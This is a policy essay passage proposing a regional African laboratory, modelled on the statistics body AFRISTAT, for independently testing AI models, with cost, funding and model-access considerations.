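The UN's scientific panel on AI is open to experts from countries with no institute. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence. The panel doesn't test models and can't demand access to them. It could compare a developer's claim with published tests and report whether anyone independent has confirmed it, which would help a ministry with no specialists. If nobody outside the company has tested the model, the panel can do little more than point that out.

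A regional laboratory could do more. AFRISTAT, based in Mali, has supported the statistical systems of mostly French-speaking African countries since 1996 and now has about 20 member states. National offices still collect the data, but AFRISTAT gives them common classifications and methods, trains their staff and sends experts to help. It also supports ERETES, a program for compiling national accounts that French and European agencies developed. AISI's software now helps other testers in a similar way. Lehohla, who came from outside the region, praised how well the French-speaking countries had organised their consumer price indices.

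An AI laboratory organized this way could do a larger share of the work itself, because the same AI model is sold in Dakar and Libreville, whereas each country's farms and shops need a separate survey. Member countries would mainly contribute speakers of their languages and knowledge of local crime. If the laboratory employed 20 people at an average cost of $100,000 and spent $500,000 on computing, an equal split among 20 countries would come to $125,000 each, roughly the cost of one good specialist. Nobody would have to work alone, and the work could continue if someone resigned.

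The members would have to pay for the staff through regular contributions set several years ahead. If donors or developers paid for one test at a time, the laboratory would soon choose its work the way the statistical offices did.

Without developers' help, the laboratory could check released models for safety in African languages, test claims made to governments considering buying a system, and rerun published results on open-weight models. It would need the developer's consent to test a closed model without its filters. Twenty governments buying together would have more bargaining power than one and could make such access a condition of public contracts. An American developer might agree, but the US government could still forbid the access, and the laboratory's members would probably find that harder to reverse than Britain did.
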